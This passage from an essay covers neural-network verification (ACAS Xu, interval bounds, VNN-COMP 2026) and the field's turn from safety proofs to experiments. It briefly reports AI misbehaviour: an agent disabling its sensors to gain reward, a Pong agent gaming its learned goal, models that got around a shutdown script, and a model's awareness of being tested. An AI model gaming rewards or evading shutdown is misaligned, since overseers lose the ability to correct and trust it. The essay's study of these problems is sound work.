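is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. So one ReLU can represent the condition "p or q or r". A network can add up the results for a thousand such conditions, and its output can reach 1,000 only if all the conditions can be true together. Anyone who could quickly verify every network could therefore quickly solve every puzzle of this kind, and nobody knows an algorithm that does this in polynomial time.

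### What Reluplex proved about aircraft

The networks that Katz and colleagues verified came from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. The original design used a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is large for certified aircraft hardware, so engineers had replaced it with 45 neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five inputs: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both. It scores five pieces of advice, "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right, and the system gives the one with the lowest score.

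Earlier versions of the system had gone through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulations can't rule out a bad answer between the tested points. Before Reluplex, dedicated verification tools could handle only networks with 10 to 20 hidden units. General-purpose solvers did badly too. Two of the best known, Z3 and CVC4, solved none of eight simple test problems when given four hours for each, while Reluplex solved each in at most 93 seconds.

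Katz and colleagues then checked ten more demanding requirements, including these:

| Situation | Requirement | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other aircraft is distant and much slower | The score of "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | Proved for 41 networks, unfinished for 4 | 110 hours |
| Similar to the first | "Clear of conflict" never gets the worst score | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 | 23 hours |
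| The other aircraft is directly ahead (two versions) | The advice is never "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 networks | 11 hours |
| The other aircraft is near and approaching from the left | The advice is "strong right" | Proved for 1 network | 5 hours |
| The aircraft are at very different heights | The advice is never a strong turn | Unfinished for 1 network | – |
| The same, after the advice "weak left" | The advice is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | False for 1 network | 11 hours |

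The two kinds of failure in this table had different causes. The failure in the last row was a real error in the network, which disagreed with the lookup table it was supposed to replace. Simulations had already shown signs of this, and the engineers planned to retrain the network. In the second row, the engineers decided that the networks were fine and the requirement was too strict. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so they may advise an aircraft that is already turning to keep turning even when the other aircraft is far away.

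These results cover what a network advises at one instant, not how the aircraft move if they follow its advice, so none of them proves that two aircraft won't collide. Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with earlier work that had identified safe regions for a related system in lookup-table form. That would come closer to the end-to-end specifications that Seshia and colleagues wanted.

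Reluplex's deductions also aren't guaranteed to be correct, because it calculates with rounded numbers for speed. It regularly measures the accumulated error and corrects it when it gets too large, but Katz and colleagues concede that this doesn't rule out a wrong answer.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

Reluplex is used to try to prove properties of a network that has already been trained. Another approach is to train the network so that the proof becomes easy. Researchers developed this approach mostly for *adversarial examples*, inputs changed very slightly to fool a network. For instance, an image classifier may recognise a photograph of a cat but label it a toaster after tiny changes to the pixels.

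Defences against such attacks had a poor record. Attackers broke several of the defences in papers accepted for one 2018 conference before the reviewers had finished. Failing to find an attack is also weak evidence that none exists. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) describes a handwritten 8 that a small network recognised correctly. A standard attack with ten random starts and 200 steps found no change of the permitted size that made the network misclassify the image, but an exhaustive search found one that made the network classify it as a 2.

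*Interval bound propagation*, the method that Gowal and colleagues studied at DeepMind, is simple enough to do by hand. Instead of one input, it sends a whole range of inputs through the network and works out the lowest and highest value each unit could have. For the braking network with speeds between 0 and 2, this goes as follows:

1. x lies between 0 and 2, so A = max(0, x) also lies between 0 and 2.
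2. 1 − x lies between −1 and 1, so B = max(0, 1 − x) lies between 0 and 1.
3. y = A + B therefore lies between 0 + 0 = 0 and 2 + 1 = 3.

This is correct but too loose to prove that y is at least 0.5. The true range is 1 to 2. The method adds the lowest value of A to the lowest value of B, but A is 0 only when the car stands still and B is 0 only at speeds of 1 or more, so the two never happen together. The bounds are tighter for a smaller range of speeds. For speeds between 0.8 and 1.2, A lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and B between 0 and 0.2, so y lies between 0.8 and 1.4, which is enough to prove the requirement for these speeds.

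For a layer with many units, the calculation uses the centre μ and the radius r of each range. If W is the layer's table of weights and b its constants, then

> new centre = Wμ + b, new radius = |W|r

where |W| means that every weight counts as positive. The ReLU is then applied to both ends of each range. All this costs about as much as running the network twice.

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, had used tighter bounds that keep track of how the units depend on the input. If a ReLU's sum s lies between a negative number ℓ and a positive number u, they replace the ReLU with three linear conditions on its output z:

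> z ≥ 0, z ≥ s, z ≤ u(s − ℓ)/(u − ℓ)

On a graph, these conditions enclose the bent line of the ReLU in a triangle. For unit B, s is 1 − x, ℓ is −1 and u is 1, so B is at least 1 − x and at most (2 − x)/2. Since A is x, y is at least x + (1 − x) = 1 and at most 1 + x/2, which never exceeds 2. Here the triangle gives the exact range of y. The method never certifies an unsafe network, but in deeper networks the triangle gives too wide a range, so the method can fail to certify a safe one.

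Both teams built their bounds into training. Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error on each image. Their training instead reduced the worst error that the bounds allowed for any small change to the image, so the network learned weights that kept the bounds tight.

Wong and Kolter trained a network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and allowed an attacker to change each pixel by up to 10% of the range from black to white. They proved that no such attack could push the error rate on the test images above 5.82%. The strongest attack they tried produced an error rate of 4.11%, compared with 82% for an ordinary network. Their network misclassified 1.80% of unchanged digits, compared with 1.07% for the ordinary one, and training it took 100 to 1,000 times as much computation. On pictures of clothing, their method raised the error rate on unchanged images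 from 9% to 22%.

Interval bounds are looser than Wong and Kolter's, but they take so little computation that Gowal and colleagues could train larger networks and try many more settings. They also began with unchanged images and gradually increased the permitted size of the changes. For changes of up to 30% per pixel on MNIST, they reduced the proven limit on the error rate from 19.32% to 8.05%. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they reduced it from 78.22% to 67.96% at changes of about 3%. On shrunken images from ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, the limit was 93.87%, only modestly better than the 99.9% error rate of random guessing.

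A certificate of this kind covers only one image and small changes to it. It shows that those changes won't alter the network's answer, but the answer itself may be wrong, and for a new image there is no known label to check it against. Wong and Kolter also point out that attackers don't have to make small changes. Other researchers had fooled face recognition with specially made glasses, and image classifiers by rotating or shifting the picture.

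### A training program without bugs

A network can also go wrong because of a bug in the software that trains it. Such bugs are hard to notice because noisy data or an unsuitable design can also make a network learn badly. *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* (Selsam, Liang and Dill, 2017) presents Certigrad, a training system with a machine-checked proof that it does what it should.

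Training relies on the gradient, which is how much the error would change if each weight changed slightly. Calculating it exactly often takes too much computation, so the program estimates it from random samples. Certigrad's theorem is that these estimates are *unbiased*, meaning that they equal the true gradient on average, though each may be too high or too low. If a programmer had written a plus instead of a minus somewhere in the calculation, the proof would have failed at that point. Selsam and colleagues used Certigrad to train a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data and generate similar data, and Certigrad performed about as well as the widely used program TensorFlow.

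The theorem is about the training program and does not cover what a network learns. If somebody labels every picture of a stop sign "speed limit", Certigrad will still calculate correct gradients, and the network will learn to mistake stop signs for speed limit signs. A proof like this rules out one source of failure, much as a verified kernel does, but people still have to choose the data and the error measure.

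### The programmes of DeepMind and Jeannette Wing

In March 2019 Pushmeet Kohli and colleagues at DeepMind, several of whom had done the work on interval bounds, set out a broader programme in *Towards Robust and Verified AI*. They proposed searching for inputs on which a system violates its specification, training systems to satisfy the specification, and proving that they do. A search that finds a failure saves the effort of looking for a proof, and training with bounds makes a later proof easier. Kohli and colleagues also wanted specifications that go beyond small changes to an image, and expected that writing these down would require new methods.

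Jeannette Wing, a computer scientist at Columbia University who had worked on formal specification for decades, made a related appeal in *Trustworthy AI* (2020). Traditional verification checks whether a program M has a property P, written M ⊨ P. Wing proposed D, M ⊨ P for machine learning, where D stands for data. The properties include fairness and robustness as well as correctness, and many are probabilistic rather than yes-or-no.

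Much of the difficulty lies in D. A team can prove that a braking network makes few mistakes on the images it was tested on, but people care about how it will perform on later images. The proof therefore has to describe data nobody has seen yet, for instance by assuming that it comes from the same distribution. If the team collected its images in a dry summer, this assumption fails once it snows. Wing's D raises the same problem as the environment E of Seshia and colleagues, and neither programme offered a general solution.

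### Network verification in 2026

Researchers have compared their verifiers every year since 2020 in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a requirement and a time limit. A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

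The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of these problems. Like most of the best tools, it combines bounds with splitting, a method called *branch and bound*. We can see how this works by returning to the interval bounds for the braking network, which failed for speeds from 0 to 2. If we divide the speeds into three ranges and calculate the bounds for each, we get:

| Speed x | A | B | Bounds on y |
|---|---|---|---|
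| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 | 0 | 1 to 2 |

In every range, y is at least 0.5, which proves the requirement. The leading tools use much tighter bounds, split units as well as inputs, and process many pieces at once on graphics processors.

Progress on the aircraft networks has been dramatic. Three tools solved all 186 combinations of network and requirement, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. Reluplex had needed hours for many of them and had failed to finish some. Other results were more mixed:

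| Problem | Parameters per network | Inputs | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 of 12 |
| Electricity grid planning | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | 68 of 69 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Hard cases from certified training | – | – | 38 of 60 |

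Some of these problems were chosen because they were hard. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the CIFAR-100 set, left out the images that a simpler method could verify. The cases in the last row come from six networks with 10,000 requirements each, and α,β-CROWN had settled 95% of those requirements within 1,000 seconds.

The safety certificates come closest to the end-to-end verification that Seshia and colleagues proposed. Each problem combines the controller, the rules of motion and the safety limits in a single network. The verifier must then prove that every state in a bounded region that belongs to a certain set is safe and leads to another state in that set. The proof about the robot on the track uses the same kind of argument.

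Another set of problems concerns the stability of a small drone, and two tools solved all 80. But to make the problems manageable, the designers had replaced the drone's equations of motion with a second neural network that approximates them, so the proofs are about a drone that moves as that network predicts.

Certified training has improved much less than verification. In 2018 Gowal and colleagues could guarantee correct answers for 32% of the CIFAR-10 test images when each pixel could change by about 3%. The best figure that Ladner and colleagues give for the same task is 35%, for a network that gets only 57% of unchanged images right. With changes a quarter as large, the best figure is 66%. Raising these figures much would require more robust networks, because faster verifiers could only settle the undecided cases, which were about 1% of the total at the larger size of change.

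The verifiers also make mistakes. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, had 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and even the winner had one. When a tool reports that a requirement holds, the judges can catch an error only if they already know the right answer or another tool finds a counterexample. The competition therefore includes problems with hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks tend to miss. In the longer term, the organisers want tools to prove every claim that a requirement holds, with a proof that a small independent checker could confirm, the kind of checker Omohundro's plan relied on from the start.

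The runner-up, Vibecheck, scored 3% less than α,β-CROWN and had no wrong answers. Two people at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. This suggests that writing a good verifier takes much less work than it used to, though people still have to specify what to verify, even with a faster tool.

### From small classifiers to language models

Only one set of problems in the main track, safeNLP, involves ordinary language. It tests whether a chatbot recognises certain important messages, such as a question about whether it is human. The designers take a sentence such as "Are you a robot?" and produce variants with spelling mistakes, changed words and different phrasing. A language model converts each variant into a point described by 30 numbers. The designers draw the smallest box containing all these points, and the verifier has to show that a small classifier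 gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The two best tools settled all 1,080 problems, proving 418 and finding counterexamples for 662.

Verification covers only the classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters, and not the language model that produces the numbers. If the language model places an unusual paraphrase outside the box, the proof doesn't apply to that paraphrase. A counterexample may also be a point in the box that no actual sentence produces. The designers suggest using verified classifiers as filters that screen messages before they reach a larger model. This could be useful, but the guarantee would cover the filter and not the larger model's replies.

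The competition includes transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. The set devoted to them has two networks, which classify small images and have two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters. The designers made them small because transformers contain more kinds of non-linear operation than simple ReLU networks and are harder to verify. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, more than two million times as many. In September 2026, the team behind NeuralSAT published a first step towards verifying large GPT models.

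Language models are hard to verify for reasons besides their size. A classifier runs once per answer, but a language model runs again for each word, with the words it has already produced added to its input. A proof about a 1,000-word reply would have to follow the possible outputs through at least 1,000 runs, and loose bounds would get looser each time. Robustness to small changes is also a poor requirement for text. An image classifier should still recognise a cat after a few pixels change, but adding the word "not" to a request often should change the reply.

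The hardest part is defining a good reply. Engineers could write each requirement for the aircraft networks as a few inequalities between numbers, but nobody has such a formula for "doesn't mislead the user" or "doesn't help a burglar". Seshia and colleagues foresaw this problem when they called specifying an AI component "hard, even impossible if the task involves a version of the Turing test", and holding a conversation is such a task.

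They advised specifying the whole system instead, and for some risks this works without any proof about the language model. If an AI agent must never delete files outside a certain folder, a short program can inspect each command and block the forbidden ones, and engineers can verify that program with existing methods. Weld and Etzioni's planner protected files in a similar way in 1994. But such a program can't stop the agent from giving a patient dangerous medical advice, because nobody has managed to write down a rule that the advice would break.

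## Why most alignment research turned to experiments

The turn to experiments began in 2016, before language models made safety proofs look even harder. Over the next eight years MIRI, the organisation most committed to a mathematical approach, changed its plans four times.

### Problems that people could test

In June 2016 researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). They illustrated five problems with a robot that cleans an office:

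- It knocks over a vase because that is faster than going around it.
- It gets a reward for seeing no mess, so it disables its own vision.
- It should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but nobody has time to check every item.
- It should try out ways of mopping without ever putting a wet mop into a socket.
- It learned to clean offices, and some of its habits are dangerous in a factory.

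Weld and Etzioni's planner had relied on the user to list what it must not disturb. Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could list everything, so they looked for a general penalty for changing the environment. A penalty for any difference from the initial state would make a robot stop other people from moving the furniture. Comparing the result with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing is better, but "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot carrying a heavy box. Amodei and colleagues therefore suggested that a robot might learn the penalty from many tasks, since painting robots and cleaning robots should both avoid knocking over furniture. They proposed experiments for each of the five problems.

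They admired the formal verification of the American aircraft collision-avoidance system, but wrote that for modern machine learning "formal verification is often not feasible". They also questioned the realisability assumption behind many theorems about ideal agents. Even if a learner's hypotheses include every possible program, it can learn only programs up to a certain length from finite data, and the program that describes the world may be longer.

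### A backflip from 900 comparisons

Paul Christiano, who had worked with Yudkowsky on self-reference in probabilistic logic, was one of the six researchers behind the list. A year later he and others tested a way to give an agent a goal that nobody can write down. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), people only have to recognise good behaviour when they see it. Three processes run side by side:

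1. The agent acts in a simulated world and learns to collect as much *predicted* reward as possible.
2. A person watches two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
3. A neural network adjusts its reward predictions to fit the person's choices.

If the network predicts a total reward of R₁ for one clip and R₂ for the other, it expects the person to pick the first with probability

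> exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

When the first clip is better by one unit, the predicted chance that a person prefers it is 73%. People sometimes make mistakes even when the choice is easy, so the team assumed that one answer in ten is random, which lowers the figure to 71%. The team chose this model of human error, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed in the same year that such a choice is unavoidable.

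On eight simulated robot tasks, about 700 comparisons were enough for the agent to do nearly as well as one that received the true reward. Results on seven Atari games were mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. The agent beat ordinary reinforcement learning at one racing game, but it never got past the first level of Q\*bert. Most strikingly, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, even though nobody had a formula for a good backflip. A typical Atari experiment cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the American minimum wage.

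Christiano and colleagues described their method as a special case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) in which the human can only state preferences. The theorems don't carry over, because the agent averages several reward predictions and treats the result as its goal, so it lacks the uncertainty that gives the robot in the off-switch game a reason to wait for the human. The agent could also go wrong in ways that only an experiment would reveal. When the team collected all the comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept the same volley going indefinitely. Asking for new comparisons throughout training helped prevent this.

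Developers later used the same basic method to turn language models into chatbots.

### MIRI tries machine learning

In May 2016 MIRI announced that half of its team would spend most of the coming year on machine learning, but it still wanted something close to proof. The new agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, asks for guarantees such as "After a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes."

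One of its eight problems comes from an old story about a neural network that the US army trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did suspiciously well because it had learned to measure brightness. All the photographs of Soviet tanks were taken on sunny days and all those of American tanks on cloudy days. Taylor and colleagues wanted a network that would detect that its training photographs showed no Soviet tanks on cloudy days and request help.

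The agenda made little progress. Jessica Taylor, who led it, explained why in *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda*. The team had picked problems that seemed important and plausibly solvable, without a strong sense of what a solution would look like. For some of them, Taylor found it hard to imagine what the premises or conclusion of a proof would be. For example, it was unclear whether the problem of getting a system to change the world, rather than what its sensors report, had a recognisable mathematical statement. MIRI's older problems had one, and Taylor thought they had gone better for that reason.

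MIRI's scores for its own work point the same way. In MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), 1 stands for limited progress and 5 for sizable progress:

| Area | 2015 | 2016 | Forecast for 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and related questions | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Reasoning about smarter successors | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Tolerating errors in an AI's goals | 1 | 1 | 1 |
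| Specifying values | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The work went well where researchers could specify exactly what they wanted, as with the logical inductor, but it went badly on the two problems most directly related to safety.

An outside reviewer thought the new agenda had changed MIRI less than its announcement suggested. According to the *2018 AI Safety Literature Review* (2018), most of MIRI's published work was still on agent foundations, its mathematical research on how an ideal agent should reason.

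### What "largely failed" in 2020

The larger change came in 2017. MIRI's senior staff now thought advanced AI might arrive sooner than they had expected, partly because AlphaGo had beaten the best human Go players without any major new idea. They started several new lines of research and kept them secret, in case the results also helped others build powerful AI faster. By then, MIRI's published work on decision theory used probability in places where it had earlier used provability, because most of MIRI's recent progress on successors had come from probabilistic methods.

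In 2018 MIRI described its secret research in general terms. The most ambitious aim was to replace gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights by which neural networks learn, with a method that people could understand from the start. The researchers wrote software to test their intuitions, much of it in the programming language Haskell. MIRI also continued its work on agent foundations. Nate Soares, its executive director, reported that he had stumbled on a solution to the original tiling problem while working on something else, and he promised a paper on it without giving a date.

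In December 2020 Soares wrote that MIRI's undisclosed research programme from 2017 had "at this point, largely failed". Readers have often mistaken this for MIRI's verdict on theorem-proving or agent foundations. In the same update, MIRI described Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism and Scott Garrabrant's new mathematical framework for agents as its most interesting public work of the year, and a staff member confirmed in an online discussion that MIRI was not scaling back agent foundations.

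The failure is weak evidence about whether safety theorems are possible, because the programme that failed relied on software and experiments. MIRI did see that programme as close in spirit to its older work. Outsiders can't learn much more from the failure, because MIRI didn't publish the details and Soares was unsure whether the theory, the execution or the difficulty of the subject was to blame. Agent foundations had stopped being MIRI's main effort three years earlier, when the staff found work they thought more promising.

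By early 2024 MIRI had put policy and public communication ahead of research. Its leaders wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people, because they no longer expected anyone to solve the technical problem in time. Research continued on a smaller scale. MIRI never joined the general turn to experiments on neural networks, and its leaders remained pessimistic about most of the work others were doing.

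### A funder's verdict

In 2016, Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, carried out the most thorough outside assessment of agent foundations. It asked MIRI for five of its best recent results and had four technical advisors and eight academics review them. The reviewers found most of the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The advisors compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years. Fallenstein and Kumar's work on HOL was an exception. Its external reviewer thought few computer scientists could have done it.

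The advisors also doubted that solving MIRI's research problems was crucial for safety. They strongly agreed that the work was unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, but gave $500,000 instead.

This evidence is weaker than the number of reviewers suggests. The academics mainly judged how much progress the papers made. The judgement about relevance came largely from the four advisors, Amodei, Christiano, Olah and Steinhardt, who had just co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". They were well qualified, but they had already chosen a different approach. MIRI had also predicted that the reviewers would be unimpressed, whether or not the work was good, because there was too little time to discuss it. That prediction could excuse bad work as easily as good work, so it is weak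 evidence about the work's quality.

Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's grants for technical AI safety, published a fuller assessment in 2017. He had spent over a hundred hours on the question, and he agreed with MIRI that AIXI and similar theories describe good reasoning badly and that mistakes in an advanced AI could be catastrophic. He doubted that agent foundations would prevent them:

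- He put the chance that its theories would apply to advanced AI at about 25%. He knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone predict or repair a fault in a working AI system. If the approach suited future systems, some of it should already be useful.
- Few AI researchers supported it, although several of them took MIRI's other concerns seriously. This lowered his estimate that mature research of this kind would help significantly to about 20%, even if people did little other alignment research.
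- He was about 75% confident that training AI to reason as people do, or in ways they approve of, was more promising. Allowing for such research, he arrived at about 10%.

His case for the alternative drew on Christiano's argument that an AI needs only a vague understanding of people to guess that they don't want it to kill them. If it understands them well enough to ask before doing anything drastic, people can correct whatever else it gets wrong. The argument is attractive, but it assumes that the AI acts on what it understands, and the Pong agent shows that a learned goal can leave out something as obvious as winning.

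Dewey still wanted MIRI to continue at its existing size. He thought a 10% chance that its work would be very useful justified funding it, particularly as few others would do that work.

### What the research was supposed to achieve

Soares replied that he did not expect the code of an advanced AI to be free of bugs or "literally proven-safe". He worried about small early decisions that are very hard to reverse. For example, in the early 1970s, the designers of the programming language C chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and programmers have been fixing the resulting security holes ever since. He thought AIXI was a poor test of whether theory is useful, because it mostly combines ideas AI researchers were already using. He considered the theories of Shannon, Turing and Bayes better examples, since engineers rely on them all the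 time.

This was a long way from the position that Muehlhauser had reported in 2013, that a design without a proof would definitely fail. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs* (Rice and Manheim, 2022), the defences of the research fall into four groups:

| Argument | What the research would have to produce | Objections |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some useful insights | Other research may be more useful, and the insights might speed up dangerous AI |
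| Deconfusion | Clearer ideas about agents and goals, perhaps without an exact theory | Work on machine learning also clarifies ideas, and a vague theory is too remote from real systems |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build at least one safe AI from scratch | Good reasoning may be too messy for such a theory, or the resulting AI too slow |
| Prediction | A theory that roughly predicts what any AI will do | The same, with a harder task |

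MIRI's staff made the deconfusion argument most often. They compared alignment to flying to the Moon, where engineers who don't know calculus or Newton's laws can't aim a rocket, however many they launch. Only the argument from precise specification comes close to the original hope of designing an AI and proving that it works as intended.

Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who made the argument from prediction, yet some critics, possibly including Dewey, seemed to be responding to it, so the two sides were partly arguing about different claims. Dewey's request for examples is a fair test of an exact theory, but clearer thinking may help without producing such examples, which makes the deconfusion argument hard to refute or support. Nine years later, none of MIRI's theories has become a standard tool for training or testing language models.

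### Missing specifications

Several explanations for the turn to experiments are plausible, though some have held up better than others. The best supported is that nobody could state what to prove. Kumar said this about Botworld and Taylor said it about machine learning, though both wanted to prove things. The method of Christiano and colleagues was attractive because it avoided this difficulty by having people choose between two video clips, which a person can do without being able to define the behavior they want, such as a backflip.

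This explanation holds in 2026 as it did in 2016, because no one has yet formally defined what it means for an assistant never to mislead its user. People can train a network to predict which answers users will find misleading and use that network as the specification. A proof would then show that the assistant satisfies the network, even where the network's predictions are wrong.

### Networks that no theory describes

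Theorems about ideal agents start from a utility function and a set of beliefs, but a trained network consists of billions of numbers, none of which is labeled as a goal. Dewey thought someone might be able to describe such a network as approximating an ideal reasoner, but that the description would not explain how the network works or how it might fail.

In an online debate about the value of proofs, one participant thought it was hopeless to try to prove that a system like MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, would accept correction. Proofs about a simpler approximation would guarantee nothing about the real network. A defender of theory answered that people could design systems to make proofs easier, for instance by dividing a system into an untrusted part and a trusted checker, as in Fallenstein and Kumar's Botworld agent. This answer is reasonable, but the leading developers have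 kept building large trained networks because those are the systems that work.

Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a network, might close the gap by recovering the network's goals and beliefs from its numbers, but it has not done so yet. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes one team's move towards tasks that researchers can test on today's models. Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 was aware of being tested was one influence on the speaker. Such research can reveal useful facts about a model, but a proof would need a description of the network that leaves out nothing important.

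### The price of a proof

Proofs also used to take enormous effort. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), the seL4 kernel took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. CompCert, a verified compiler, took about three person-years and 42,000 lines. A team of mathematicians spent six years on a computer-checked proof of the Feit–Thompson theorem, a result in algebra.

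AI has removed most of this labor. In February 2026 Theorem, a company that builds AI for verification, translated all 1,276 statements of a logic textbook from one proof language into another. This took about two days of human work, and Theorem estimates that it would have taken 2.75 person-years by hand. Mathematicians had expected the computer-checked version of Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to take several years, but SiliconANGLE reports that a model at Anthropic finished it in 11 days with little human guidance. The result has about 13 million lines, which would take 1,300 person-years to write at the seL4 team's pace, although machine-written proofs are probably much wordier than human ones.

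AI agents have also proved properties of working software, such as the data-compression program in Lean. The labour of writing proofs therefore no longer explains much of the turn to experiments, and it may never have been the main reason. Most of the theorems about AIXI, the off switch and logical induction needed only a few people with pencil and paper. Among the attempts to make an agent safe by proof, the Botworld project is the clearest example of one that ran short of labour. Easier proofs are most useful where somebody can write down the statement to be proved, as with Fermat's Last Theorem or the claim that a program doesn't crash, each of which fits on one line. They also do little for the verification of large networks, where the main obstacle is the number of cases a computer has to check.

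### Deadlines, results and money

Researchers turned to existing systems partly because they thought advanced AI might arrive soon. In slides from August 2016, MIRI justified its machine-learning agenda by assuming that advanced AI might arrive within 20 years and might resemble the machine learning of the time. In 2020 Soares gave up on the secret programme partly because it was moving too slowly for a field "working under a deadline". In a poll in late 2023, MIRI's researchers gave a median estimate of nine years until the arrival of AI with general human abilities.

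AI progress since then has strengthened the case for hurrying. But a deadline is a reason to avoid any research that will take too long, including experiments, which is why MIRI's leaders moved to policy. If AI can do years of proof work in days, it may also speed up theoretical research, at least once somebody has stated the problem.

A deadline alone would not have turned researchers to experiments. They also needed a workable method, and Christiano and colleagues supplied one that worked on real systems, cost little to try and produced results within a day. A student could improve on it and show the improvement in a graph. Work on the Löbian obstacle had no comparable method. The advantage of experiments has since grown, because there are now far more capable models to test and far more people who know how to test them.

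Experiments have not supplied the assurance that proofs were meant to give. The models that got around their shutdown script had been trained extensively on human preferences. Dewey himself accepted that some failures might appear only in very capable systems, which would behave well in every earlier test. He thought it more likely that informative failures would come first, and there have been many. But tests of today's models can't establish whether these include the kinds that matter most.

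Lack of money is the weakest explanation for the turn to experiments. Open Philanthropy increased its support for MIRI after its sceptical review, granting $3.75 million over three years in 2017. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017), this was largely because an outstanding machine-learning researcher had reviewed logical induction very favourably, though most of the funder's advisors remained doubtful. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) records another $2.65 million over two years. MIRI's spending rose from $1.65 million in 2015 to more than $7.4 million in 2020, the year it gave up on its largest programme. It was so well funded that winter that it held no formal fundraiser.

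Money may have mattered more for newcomers. Dewey expected most of the value of his grants to come from drawing people into the field, and he thought agent foundations was worse at this because so few AI researchers found it interesting. A young researcher in 2017 could do experiments with colleagues at a large laboratory or study self-trust with a handful of mathematicians. That difference would have moved the field towards experiments even if both approaches had been equally promising.

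### The revival since 2023

Hopes for provable safety returned once AI could write proofs. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro argued in "Provably Safe Systems" that powerful AI should produce programs together with proofs of their safety, which people could check with simple software. Dalrymple and colleagues set out a general framework the following year, and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) committed £59 million to a programme called Safeguarded AI, led by Dalrymple. The main objection is that making proofs easier to produce doesn't make the model of the physical world they rely on more accurate. To prove that a drug is harmless, for example, an AI would need a model of the human body that includes every way the drug could do harm, and biologists don't have one. Supporters answer that AI could help build better models, and that many useful proofs, such as those about software,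 require modelling much less of the physical world.
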